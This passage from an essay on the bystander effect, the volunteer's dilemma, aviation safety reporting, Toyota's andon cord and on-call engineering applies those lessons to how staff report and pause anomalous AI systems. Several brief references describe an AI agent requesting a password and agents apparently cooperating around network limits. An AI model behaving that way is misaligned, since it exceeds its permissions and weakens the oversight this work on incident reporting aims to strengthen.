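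The footage does not refute the laboratory work, as Philpot and colleagues point out, because they had no comparison with people who were alone. With four out of 16 people intervening, most of those present did nothing that the researchers counted. The overall rate is also much higher than in some earlier studies. One based on police files found mediation by bystanders in 11% of disputes, another found intervention in 74%, and observers in bars recorded between 26% and 40%. Philpot and colleagues think that many interventions are missing from files and observers' records. Their own definition was generous, since a calming gesture was enough, but the footage had no sound, so they could not count anyone who only spoke. All the conflicts took place in city centres, many of them near bars, and everybody present could see that two people were fighting. The footage is therefore good evidence that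 a crowd helps when the problem is obvious, but weak evidence of what people do when they are unsure what is wrong.

### Colleagues who know the same thing

Unlike people on a street, employees will meet again and usually have a manager to tell. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same reluctance among employees in *The voice bystander effect*. They studied teams and their managers in a Fortune 500 company, ran a laboratory experiment with undergraduates arranged in a hierarchy, and gave American workers a scenario to respond to. Each person was less willing to raise an issue when several people knew about it.

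They expected the effect to be strongest where a person's colleagues got on well with the manager, and their evidence supported this. An employee whose colleagues all find it easy to talk to the manager can reasonably suppose that one of them will mention the problem. This is awkward for companies, because managers usually build good relations with staff partly to hear bad news sooner. Managers could presumably counter the effect by telling employees that they want to hear from each of them, even if someone else has already spoken.

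Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, reports that the two experiments included 163 students and 440 working adults. It adds that the results held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe to speak and whether they thought speaking would make a difference. So fear and a sense of futility probably don't explain this kind of silence, and a company that protects people who report would still have to address it separately.

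The study inside the company was correlational, so the teams where many people shared information may also have differed in other ways. The scenario study asked people what they would do, which is easier than doing it. All three studies measured how willing each employee was to speak up. Stalder's distinction applies here too, because if one of six employees speaks up, the manager has heard about the problem, however reluctant the other five were.

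People can also leave work to a machine. Cymek and colleagues (2023) had people inspect circuit boards for defects and found that those who checked after a robot looked less carefully than those who worked alone. Pluralistic ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because a robot shows no reaction that people could misread as calm. The experiment gives some support to the worry that staff oversee automated systems less closely once they trust them. Because it tested how carefully people looked rather than whether they reported what they found, it applies most directly to employees who review what an automated monitor has already passed as harmless.

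### The volunteer's dilemma

Darley and Latané thought their subjects were caught between the guilt of not helping and the embarrassment of overreacting. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of choice mathematically in the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n people see the same anomaly and all decide at the same time, without talking, whether to report it. If at least one of them reports it, everyone gets a benefit b. Anyone who reports it bears a loss c, such as a wasted afternoon or a delayed launch. The loss is smaller than the benefit, so someone who saw the anomaly alone would always report it.

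Let q be the chance that any one of them stays silent. A person who reports gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless all of the n − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Silence is therefore worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If reporting were worth more than this, everyone would report, and each would then do better by leaving it to the others. If silence were worth more, nobody would report, and each would then do better by speaking up. When everyone behaves alike, the only stable point is the one at which both choices are worth the same:

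b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody at all reports when all n are silent, which has probability q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

With six observers, the exponent is 6/5. Let b be 1, so that c is the cost of reporting as a share of the benefit. The chance that nobody reports is 33% at c = 0.4, 14.5% at c = 0.2 and 6.3% at c = 0.1, although even at c = 0.1 each observer reports only 37% of the time. Each halving of c cuts the chance that nobody reports by more than half, which supports short forms and managers who don't show annoyance at false alarms.

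Doubt about whether an anomaly matters has the same effect as a higher cost of reporting. Suppose that cost is 0.1, but each observer thinks there is only a one in four chance that the anomaly matters. The expected benefit falls to 0.25, the ratio c/b rises to 0.4, and the chance that nobody reports goes from 6.3% back up to 33%. If observers put the chance that it matters below one in ten, even a lone observer would stay silent. In this model, helping staff recognise a serious anomaly can do as much good as lowering the cost of reporting.

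The formula also implies that larger groups fail more often. At c = 0.1, a lone observer always reports, but two observers both stay silent 1% of the time and six all stay silent 6.3% of the time, with the figure approaching 10% in very large groups. The experiments mostly contradict this prediction, although they do support the fall in each person's readiness to act. Stalder found that larger groups of separated bystanders were more likely to produce a helper, and Philpot and colleagues found the same on the street.

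The seizure experiment allows a rough check of the model. Among subjects who believed that one other person was listening, 38% had not acted when the voice stopped, which implies a c/b of 0.38. At that ratio, the model predicts that 21% of subjects with four fellow listeners would act, and that a real group of five would all stay silent 30% of the time. In the experiment, 31% of these subjects acted, which implies that all five would stay silent only 16% of the time. The model also predicts that every lone listener will act, but 15% had not acted when the voice stopped. Some groups had only 13 subjects, so these figures are imprecise, but the model underestimates how often groups respond and overestimates how often lone listeners do. A likely reason is that people differ. If a few will report whatever the others do, a larger group is more likely to contain one of them.

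In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, the economist Pol Campos-Mercade (2021) tested the game experimentally and reached the conclusion in the title. The game plausibly explains why each person holds back, even if nobody consciously calculates, because a habit of leaving things to other people could produce the same pattern. When Darley and Latané gave their subjects a list of thoughts they might have had during the seizure, most ticked very few, and the most common was that they hadn't known exactly what was happening. But a company can't necessarily use a model of individual reluctance to predict how often a group will fail to act.

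It also makes several assumptions that often don't hold in offices. All six people have noticed the anomaly, know that the others have too, and agree on the costs and benefits. None of them gains anything by being the one to speak, and none is personally penalized for silence. (A penalty shared by the whole team would enter the formula as a larger b.) One report is enough, and whoever receives it acts on it, which did not happen at OpenAI on 27 June.

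### Adding an owner and an automatic pause

The game also has stable outcomes in which one person always reports and the other five never do. These are stable because none of the six would gain by changing. The rules of the game do not determine who reports, but a company can do so by naming the person responsible for reporting.

Real owners are sometimes ill, busy or wrong. Suppose that the burden of reporting is 0.1 and that the owner acts on 90% of anomalies. A report from any of the other five then makes a difference only in the 10% of cases that the owner misses, so it is worth at most 0.1, the same as the burden. If another of the five might also report, it is worth less than the burden. All five therefore stop reporting, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 6.3% to 10%.

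The company then adds an automatic rule that pauses the AI system and catches 80% of the anomalies the owner misses. The failure rate falls to 20% of 10%, or 2%. But the owner may relax once the rule is there. If he acts on only 75% of anomalies, the failure rate is 20% of 25%, or 5%.

| Arrangement (six observers, b = 1, c = 0.1) | Chance that nothing stops the harm |
|---|---|
| No owner | 6.3% |
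| Owner acts 90% of the time, the other five stop reporting | 10% |
| The same, with an automatic pause that catches 80% of what the owner misses | 2% |
| The same pause, with an owner who has relaxed to 75% | 5% |

On these numbers, having an owner with no backup is worse than having no owner, unless the owner acts on more than about 94% of anomalies. In the model, a less reliable owner can even be safer. If there is no automatic pause and the owner acts only 75% of the time, the other five people have a reason to stay alert, and each reports about a fifth of the time. The failure rate is then 8%, lower than when everyone relies on an owner who acts 90% of the time.

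All of this depends on the other five withdrawing as soon as it suits them, and some evidence suggests that people do not. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports a survey of what people said they would do if someone's heart stopped at a station. About 74% were willing to call for help, whether or not they had noticed station staff nearby, though noticing the staff did reduce the share willing to use a defibrillator themselves, from 33.5% to 27.4%. Darley and Latané found something similar when they told five subjects that the other listener worked in a hospital emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure.

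Five subjects and a survey of intentions are weak evidence, but both suggest that people leave the difficult task to whoever is competent and still do the easy one. Reporting an anomaly to its owner can be made about as easy as calling for help. If the other five kept reporting as often as they did without an owner, the share of cases in which nobody acts would be only 1%. If they reported half as often, it would be 3.6%. In this example, requiring everyone who sees an anomaly to report it, even when it has an owner, could cut the failure rate by up to nine percentage points if staff obey the rule.

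The figure of 75% for the relaxed owner doesn't come from an experiment either. The circuit-board inspectors make it plausible that he would relax, but a strictly self-interested owner in this model would not, at least with this pause. Without the pause, he lost the whole benefit of 1 by ignoring an anomaly and saved 0.1. With it, he loses 0.2 on average, so acting is still worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin. If the pause caught more than 90% of what he missed, he would be better off not looking. A pause that catches 95%, with an owner who has stopped looking, fails 5% of the time, compared with 2% for a pause that catches 80% with an owner who still acts 90% of the time. A company that improves its automatic rule may therefore need to give the owner another reason to pay attention, such as having to explain each anomaly that only the rule caught.

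The example also leaves out the losses from pausing a harmless system. The 2% failure rate assumes that the pause and the owner fail for unrelated reasons. None of the bystander experiments tested this assumption, and it may well be false for AI anomalies, because engineers who have never seen a certain kind of behaviour are unlikely to have written a rule to catch it. If the pause caught only 40% of the anomalies that the owner missed, the failure rate would be 6%, about the same as for six people with no owner and no pause.

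## Immunity for those who report: aviation in the United States

In the volunteer's dilemma, nobody gains personally by being the one who reports. Since the 1970s, American aviation has offered its staff such a gain by often waiving the penalty for those who promptly report their own mistakes. The arrangement was created in response to a crash that another crew's report had failed to prevent.

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) reports that a controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes. The captain noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400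 feet for a nearby route. But he believed that the controller would have given him an altitude limit if it were unsafe to descend all the way, so he went down to 1,800 feet.

Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United. When the crew reviewed the chart afterwards, they saw they had descended too early, and they told their company. United had started a programme that January under which pilots could report safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

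The company investigated by asking several of its other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the company saw no need to recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, change anything. It reminded its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude. It also spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and its representative left believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles. The reminder never reached TWA's crew, who were cleared at 44 miles. Earlier that morning, a pilot from a third airline had also been unsure about the altitude. He asked the controller for a safe minimum and landed without trouble, but this resolved the problem only for his own flight.

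Protection from punishment had led the October crew to speak up. Their warning was lost because the company treated a trap in the system as one captain's misreading, and because airlines had no regular way to warn one another. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and took that as a sufficient explanation. But witnesses told the NTSB that fear of punishment had kept others from reporting unsafe conditions to the FAA and the airlines, and they recommended immunity for anyone who reported a hazard.

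### Reporting to an agency that cannot punish

The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and handed it to NASA that August. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a scheme run by the body that enforces the rules, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, while the FAA pays for it and grants the immunity.

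FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a NASA form. A separate strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts screen the report. They send accounts of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
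3. For everything else, the analysts can use the strip to ask the writer for more detail. They then stamp it with the time, return it and keep no copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify the writer or other people in the account. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who need to know.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to enforce its rules, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. The pilot can then show the stamped strip, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous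 five years. And she must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned, or should have learned, of it. Even if she meets all four conditions, the FAA may still record that she broke the rule.

### Company, union and regulator at one table

NASA destroys the link between a report and its writer, so nobody can later retrain the writer or ask them how a repair is going. A second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), keeps the names and relies on an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA first published guidance for it in January 1997, and by 2009 it covered 73 airlines.

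Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an employee reports to the airline, and a committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews the report. They must agree on whether to accept it and what to do about it, though each member only has to find the decision tolerable. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides. Once they accept a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the airline may not use what she wrote to discipline her. She loses this protection if she doesn't complete any extra training or counselling required of her.

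The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and of events outside the employee's job, as well as any that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. It may also exclude someone who keeps repeating a mistake it has already dealt with. The FAA has become more generous over time. In 2009 it still sent warning letters to employees whose violations it had also learned about from another source, but it stopped doing this for accepted reports in October 2015. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise.

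### When silence is the greater risk

A pilot who strays from her altitude often can't tell whether anyone noticed. Filing a report with NASA within ten days takes her perhaps an hour. If she doesn't file and the FAA learns of the mistake in the third week, it is too late to get the waiver. She therefore has to decide before she knows what other people will do. The more people who might have seen the mistake, the stronger her reason to report it, unlike in the bystander effect, where the presence of others makes each person less likely to act.

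Under ASAP, a colleague's report can also put pressure on staff to file their own. If a captain's report names her first officer in a possible violation and he has filed nothing, the committee may invite him to submit a report. If he declines, the matter goes to the FAA for investigation, so he can't safely leave the reporting to the captain.

The formula for the volunteer's dilemma shows how much this could matter. The net cost of reporting falls from c to c − d, where d is the penalty each person expects to avoid by reporting (the chance that the FAA would otherwise find out, multiplied by the harm the penalty would do). For six people who have all broken the same rule, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, a d of 0.05 cuts the chance that nobody reports from 6.3% to 2.7%. If d is larger than c, each of them does better by reporting, whatever the others do.

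Figures from smaller operators are consistent with this. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs ASAP programmes for charter airlines, and its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. That is an average of about 1.4 reports per event, so some people filed a report even though a colleague had already done so. The count can't include events that nobody reported.

A major limitation of this incentive is that a waiver motivates only people who may have broken a rule. The six employees who saw the AI agent request a password had done nothing wrong, so the FAA's kind of immunity would have given them no new reason to report it, though it would give one to an engineer who had misconfigured the sandbox. To motivate witnesses this way, a company would have to make it a violation to stay silent, then waive the penalty for those who report in time.

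The waiver is also a weak incentive to report when only one person knows of a mistake and is confident that nobody else will find out. ASAP partly makes up for this. If the report is the only evidence of an event, the committee doesn't hold a late report against the employee, so she can still come forward later if her conscience troubles her.

### Two million reports

Reports to the system rose from an average of about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and the total has passed 2.3 million. Online forms made filing easier, and organisations may send NASA copies of reports from their own programmes, so some of these reports had already reached an airline. The growth therefore reflects more than a greater willingness to report.

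By 1996, NASA had issued more than 2,500 alerts about hazards such as confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. It wrote then that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. This is plausible, since each alert gives somebody the chance to fix a hazard, but NASA didn't compare the results with what would have happened without the system. Accidents in the United States have become rarer over the past 20 years even though aircraft fly more hours, but reporting is only one of many possible causes. The crash of flight 514 also prompted calls for changes in how controllers speak to pilots and for equipment that warns pilots of rising ground (Werfelman, 2024), and this equipment works even if nobody files a report.

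The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. In March 1996, airline pilots wrote 71% of the reports and air traffic controllers 3%, which reflects who finds the scheme useful as much as who sees the most danger. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify what people write. Changes in the totals are hard to interpret too. Charter operators' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer or fewer people may have reported.

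Reporting can be close to complete under some conditions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault and often leave a mark on the aircraft, so pilots probably report a smaller share of their ordinary errors.

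Self-interest also affects what pilots report. AOPA writes that pilots often file with NASA to obtain the waiver. The scheme relies on this defensive filing, and a hazard is just as real when the pilot reporting it wants protection. However, defensive filing skews the reports towards mistakes that somebody else might have seen, and it gives pilots a reason to make a doubtful decision sound unintentional.

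A more serious weakness is that immunity takes effect whether or not anyone repairs the fault. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) criticised this. One airline received 310 ASAP reports in a quarter but identified only three safety improvements. Many of the 310 may have been minor or described the same few problems, but the FAA could not tell because its inspectors' summaries left out what the other reports were about. At another airline, missed checklist items were the most serious problem in early 2006 and were still appearing two quarters later. An airline may still decline a committee's recommendation about a fault in its systems, provided the programme's manager records the reason.

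The auditors also found that the FAA was not analysing ASAP reports nationally, because airlines feared disclosure and kept the data on their own computers. Part of the 1974 problem therefore remained. An airline could learn of a hazard from its own pilots while pilots at other airlines encountered it without warning, unless the pilots who reported it also wrote to NASA or their airline chose to share the report.

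### The line between error and recklessness

Between 2006 and 2009, pilots at four airlines lost their ASAP programmes because the parties disagreed about how to treat those who reported. Delta's pilots withdrew in December 2006. The airline had been giving extra flying tests to some pilots who filed reports, and the union thought even interviewing them was improper. At American Airlines, which had taken part for 14 years, the parties disagreed about whether the company could discipline a pilot if it had learned of the event independently. "We will not accept any process that labels our pilots as reckless," the union said, according to NBC DFW. American's programme ended in October 2008, and those at Comair and US Airways lapsed around the same time.

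The quarrels were partly about other things. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) blames both management and the union for letting the programme end during contract negotiations. Any party may leave an ASAP at any time, so threatening to leave is useful in bargaining. Delta and its pilots agreed to restore their programme in January 2009 after the FAA urged them to, and American followed in March. Nobody can know how many reports pilots would have written in the meantime. They could still report to NASA, but their airlines then had less chance to learn what had happened and correct it.

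The pilots and airlines were arguing over just culture, the policy of protecting honest error but not recklessness. James Reason, the psychologist who developed the Swiss cheese model of accidents, popularised the idea in the 1990s. He thought that people would report only if they trusted the organisation not to punish ordinary mistakes, but that a complete amnesty would lose the respect of staff who saw colleagues go unpunished for dangerous behaviour. As one test, he recommended asking whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual.

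Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objected that there is no clear line between error and recklessness for investigators to find. People draw it afterwards, when they know how badly things turned out. He therefore thought it more important to settle who has the authority to draw it.

A death at El Paso airport in January 2006 supports Dekker's view. An engine killed a mechanic who was checking it for an oil leak while two pilots ran it. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for protection under their airline's ASAP. The committee decided that they had not intentionally disregarded safety, and accepted the case. Another FAA inspector thought they had been reckless to run the engine at high power at the passenger gate, and his complaint led to the audit. The NTSB pointed instead to poor training of contract mechanics and to a rule about running engines that the airport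 had failed to pass on. The pilots received warning letters for "careless operation". The other mechanics involved also asked for protection, but a committee turned them down.

The committee's membership also mattered. The FAA's inspector had once flown for the same airline, and he passed the complaint to the airline and the union even though such complaints are confidential under FAA guidance. The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, as NASA does, because investigators examine them anyway. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid with a process they trusted than with investigators, and its 2020 guidance still does not list accidents among the exclusions.

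FAA guidance in 2006 excluded "intentional disregard for safety" without defining it, and gave only two examples, one of them a first officer who falsely claimed to have checked a wing for ice. The FAA now defines reckless conduct as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. This is clearer, but a committee still has to decide what counts as gross. In FAA surveys, 50% of respondents in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007 said that people saw ASAP as an amnesty. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so the changes between years mean little. By "amnesty" the auditors meant the belief that any corrective or enforcement action after a report, even extra training, was inappropriate. They cited the withdrawals at the four airlines as examples of the trouble this confusion caused.

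### What AI proposals borrow

Most proposals for AI borrow aviation's idea of a shared record that includes failures that did no harm. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent body receive compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. It also recommends an agency to investigate major incidents, much as the NTSB does. Wei and Heim draw on the separation between NASA and the FAA to argue that a single system can rarely be used both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that might fine them for it. They conclude that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

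*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) calls for "blameless" reporting modeled on aviation. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, admits that companies and governments have not participated as he had hoped. American aviation reporting has never been fully blameless, because the FAA can still record a violation and both schemes exclude deliberate ones. An AI company that promised its staff they would never face blame would eventually have to break that promise.

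Aviation's incentive also depends on a penalty that the regulator controls. The FAA licenses pilots, so it can offer not to suspend them. AI engineers need no licence, and the risks they face in reporting come mostly from their employer, such as a poor review, an annoyed manager or dismissal. ASAP is therefore a closer model for them than NASA's system, but its committee needs an employee representative and an inspector from a regulator. The new legal duties to report serious AI incidents fall on companies and don't by themselves give engineers anything to gain from reporting.

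AI also lacks a recipient like NASA, which understands the technical details, has no power to punish and has kept its promise of confidentiality for decades. The AI Incident Database is independent, but Wei and Heim note that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of its top contributors come from civil society, not industry. Reports would also be harder to anonymise. Thousands of crews fly into Dulles, so any of them could have written an account of an early descent there. If only a dozen people can see the logs of an unreleased model, a description of its odd behaviour may identify the writer however carefully someone edits it.

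The conflict between candour and legal risk may be the hardest to resolve. Engineers learn most from a detailed account of what went wrong and why, but McGregor points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same document. Courts can order a company to hand over such records, and a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google in a social media addiction case made technology companies warier of creating them. Many instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which avoid the word "harm".

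Aviation has not fully solved this problem either. Federal law protects some volunteered safety data from public disclosure, but in 2009 the president of the Flight Safety Foundation was still asking for better protection in court (*FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP*). McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, for which they already have channels that companies accept. He welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the terms and start with voluntary measures. Within companies, he wants lawyers to turn incident records into engineering requirements without adding to the firm's liability. This could get repairs made that would otherwise stall. But the next team won't learn from a requirement to block a certain kind of network access that the agents had been cooperating, and a lawyer has good reason to leave that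 out.

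## Authority to stop the work: Toyota's assembly line and on-call duty in software firms

United's pilots reported their early descent near Dulles in October 1974, but nobody who heard about it stopped other crews from making the same one. Reporting a problem doesn't settle who may stop the work or what happens if that person hesitates. Toyota settled both questions in its factories by letting any assembly worker start a short countdown, after which the line stops unless somebody has dealt with the problem. Software firms use a looser arrangement, in which an engineer on duty answers alarms at any hour.

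### A rope and a countdown

Toyota's device, the andon cord, is a rope that runs above the assembly line (*andon* is Japanese for a lantern). Mark Graban, a management consultant, quotes the company's own description in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), and another post on Lean Blog (2026) explains how a team leader cancels a stop:

1. A worker who notices something wrong pulls the rope, and a lamp with the number of her workstation lights up on a large signboard.
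2. The line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends.
3. The leader of her small team hurries over and helps her correct the problem.
4. If they succeed in time, the leader pulls the rope again and the line runs on. If they don't, it stops at the fixed position.

The post puts the countdown at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that the worker and her leader had 60 seconds, about the time that workers on that plant's car line had for each job. Most pulls don't stop the line, and when one does, waiting for the fixed position also keeps the stations in step with one another.

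Accounts differ on who makes the final decision to stop the line. Shook (2010) writes in *How to Change a Culture* that the line stops only after the team leader decides to let it. When a reader of Toyota UK's *Andon* asked which of two conflicting descriptions was correct, the company replied that the line will ultimately stop if nobody can resolve the issue. The accounts are consistent if pulling the cord stops the line by default and the leader must act to keep it moving. But the mechanism doesn't check whether the problem is solved, so a leader under pressure could pull the cord a second time and let the fault through.

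The delay makes it much easier to speak up. In 1995, at another company's plant near Detroit that had no such delay, Shook saw a worker attach the wrong part to a car. The worker realised his mistake as the car moved away, but he had no rope and no team leader nearby. He could stop the line only with a red button about 30 paces away, which would have shut down the whole line at once and brought a supervisor he probably did not want to see. He did nothing, and Shook believes that nobody else ever found out.

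Each signal at Toyota also goes to one person who has time to respond. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), a team leader's job is to be available, and when there are no new calls he should be investigating the causes of earlier ones. A worker who pulls the cord therefore doesn't have to decide whom to tell or wonder whether anyone will come.

When Toyota and General Motors (GM) were planning a joint plant, some GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that workers would be obliged to stop it whenever they found a problem. A worker who is only allowed to stop the line can reasonably leave that to someone else.

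Assembly workers have an advantage over the six employees who saw the AI agent's password request. Toyota specifies each job in detail, so a worker knows how it should go and can treat anything that keeps her from finishing it as a problem. An engineer reading an agent's logs has no such standard, so AI staff would need a cord they could pull on suspicion alone. Any of the six could start a timer, and the agent would pause when the timer ran out unless a named person had explained the request. False alarms would be common, so the timer would need to run long enough for someone to investigate but not long enough for the agent to do much harm.

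### Two thousand pulls a week, or two

A worker still has reasons not to pull the overhead cord. Pulling it lights up her station's number and brings a supervisor over. Graban points out that if she doesn't pull it, she goes home at the same time and somebody else has to deal with the defect later. He thinks the cord works only where supervisors arrive without irritation and treat a false alarm as a good catch. For him, the real test is how they respond when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row.

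The few published counts suggest that plants differ enormously. *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (Graban, Lean Blog, 2026) cites a 2007 news report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, gives a much higher figure for the Kentucky plant, which it attributes to the plant's virtual tour: 5,000 pulls a day, or 25,000 over a five-day week. The two Toyota counts may come from different years or cover different kinds of call, so neither is reliable, but any plausible correction would still leave Toyota far above Ford.

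According to Graban, Ford had worked with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders to answer workers' calls for help. Its finance department then compared the plant with a sister plant that had similar output and quality without team leaders. Graban implies that this comparison doomed the role. A leader waiting to help looks idle in the accounts, which don't show the defects he prevents. The news report had blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers, which may also have contributed.

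Former Ford employees told Graban that people hid fewer problems under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, and that much of the improvement has since eroded. Graban warns that almost all of these employees left between 2003 and 2008, so they know about most of Mulally's tenure only secondhand.

### What General Motors copied from NUMMI

Toyota ran the joint plant, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), in a former GM factory in Fremont, California. The factory had some of GM's worst quality and labour relations when it closed in 1982. When NUMMI began production in December 1984, 99% of its production workers had worked at the GM factory. The managers had argued about the cord beforehand. "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest," Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues.

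Within two years the plant was almost twice as productive as GM Fremont had been in its best years, and its quality was higher than at any other domestic car plant. Absence fell from over 20% to under 3%. Workers filed about 50 formal grievances a year, roughly as many as the old plant had received every two weeks.

Toyota changed much more at NUMMI than the cord. Teams had four to six members, and their leaders were hourly union members who earned an extra 50 cents an hour and had no supervisory powers, so the person who responded to a cord pull could not discipline the worker who made it. In the contract, NUMMI also promised to cut managers' pay and take back work from contractors before laying anyone off. Many workers doubted this until 1987 and 1988, when weak sales left the plant running below 65% of capacity. The company laid off no shop-floor workers and instead sent them to training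 classes or gave them other work, such as planning production of the next model. The promise matters for the cord because people have little reason to expose waste in their own jobs if doing so may get those jobs cut.

Shook, who worked for Toyota on training NUMMI's American staff, calls the cord the best example of how the plant's culture changed. He may be right, but nobody can separate the cord's effect from the effects of the teams, the training and the job security, because NUMMI introduced them all together. Fear may also have contributed. Adler and colleagues cite data showing that workers who found other jobs after GM Fremont closed took pay cuts averaging about 40%, so the workers NUMMI rehired had strong reasons to cooperate.

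GM's own plants provide a rough comparison. *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) found that GM at first tried to import separate pieces of the system, including andon cords, and failed because the pieces needed a team structure around them. GM did not lack information, since Toyota had given it full access to pretty much everything it did, according to a column by Shook for the Lean Enterprise Institute. An earlier article, *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005), credits knowledge from NUMMI with a key part in GM's steady improvement over the following decades. A company can evidently copy the arrangement if it also copies the team structure, which is expensive.

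Some of the strongest criticism of NUMMI came from the American labour movement. In the socialist magazine Against the Current (1989), Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter argued that managers used the lights to find slack. If no lights came on, the line could run faster, so managers could speed it up until workers at the weakest stations began to call for help. A worker who pulls the cord may therefore be marking her own job for closer attention. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* adds that workers at NUMMI and several similar plants voted out union leaders who had championed the system.

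These critics were campaigning against the system, and interviews by Adler and colleagues in the mid-1990s give a more mixed picture. Many workers were still enthusiastic about cooperation, though almost everyone noted tensions between that ideal and daily life in the plant. The critics did identify a real weakness, because managers can use the same signals to help workers or to press them harder, and workers will pull the cord less if they suspect it will bring pressure instead of help.

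Automatic stops can have the same fault. Labor Notes describes a GM worker in Ohio whose electric tool raises an alert if it doesn't detect the correct number of turns, and the line shuts down if nobody fixes the problem quickly. She doesn't need the courage to pull a cord, but the stop still singles her out.

### One engineer with a pager

A web service runs all night with nobody watching it, so software firms have to alert someone when there is a problem. Google's engineers described how they do this in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), edited by Betsy Beyer and colleagues, and in a second volume, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). Many other firms have adopted parts of the method.

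When monitoring software detects a serious fault, it pages the engineer who is on call. Google typically gives the engineer five minutes to respond for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. In some teams, a second engineer receives any page that the first one misses. Google compensates staff for on-call duty outside office hours with money or time off, up to a cap, so they are rewarded for being available even if no alarm goes off.

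If the problem is large, the engineer declares an incident and someone becomes incident commander. The book advises declaring one if a second team has to help, if customers can see the fault, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. The commander assigns the other roles and keeps any she has not assigned, so that someone is responsible for each task. Only the operations team may change the system during the incident. To hand over command, she explicitly tells her successor that he is now in charge and stays until he confirms it.

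Afterwards the team writes a blameless postmortem, a review that assumes everyone acted in good faith on the information they had. As in aviation's reporting schemes, the purpose is to get an honest account. Google's book describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service. He reversed the release immediately, which kept the outage to four minutes. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause at a company meeting attended by the founders. His colleagues were rewarding the quick reversal, which he might have delayed if he had been afraid to admit that his release caused the outage.

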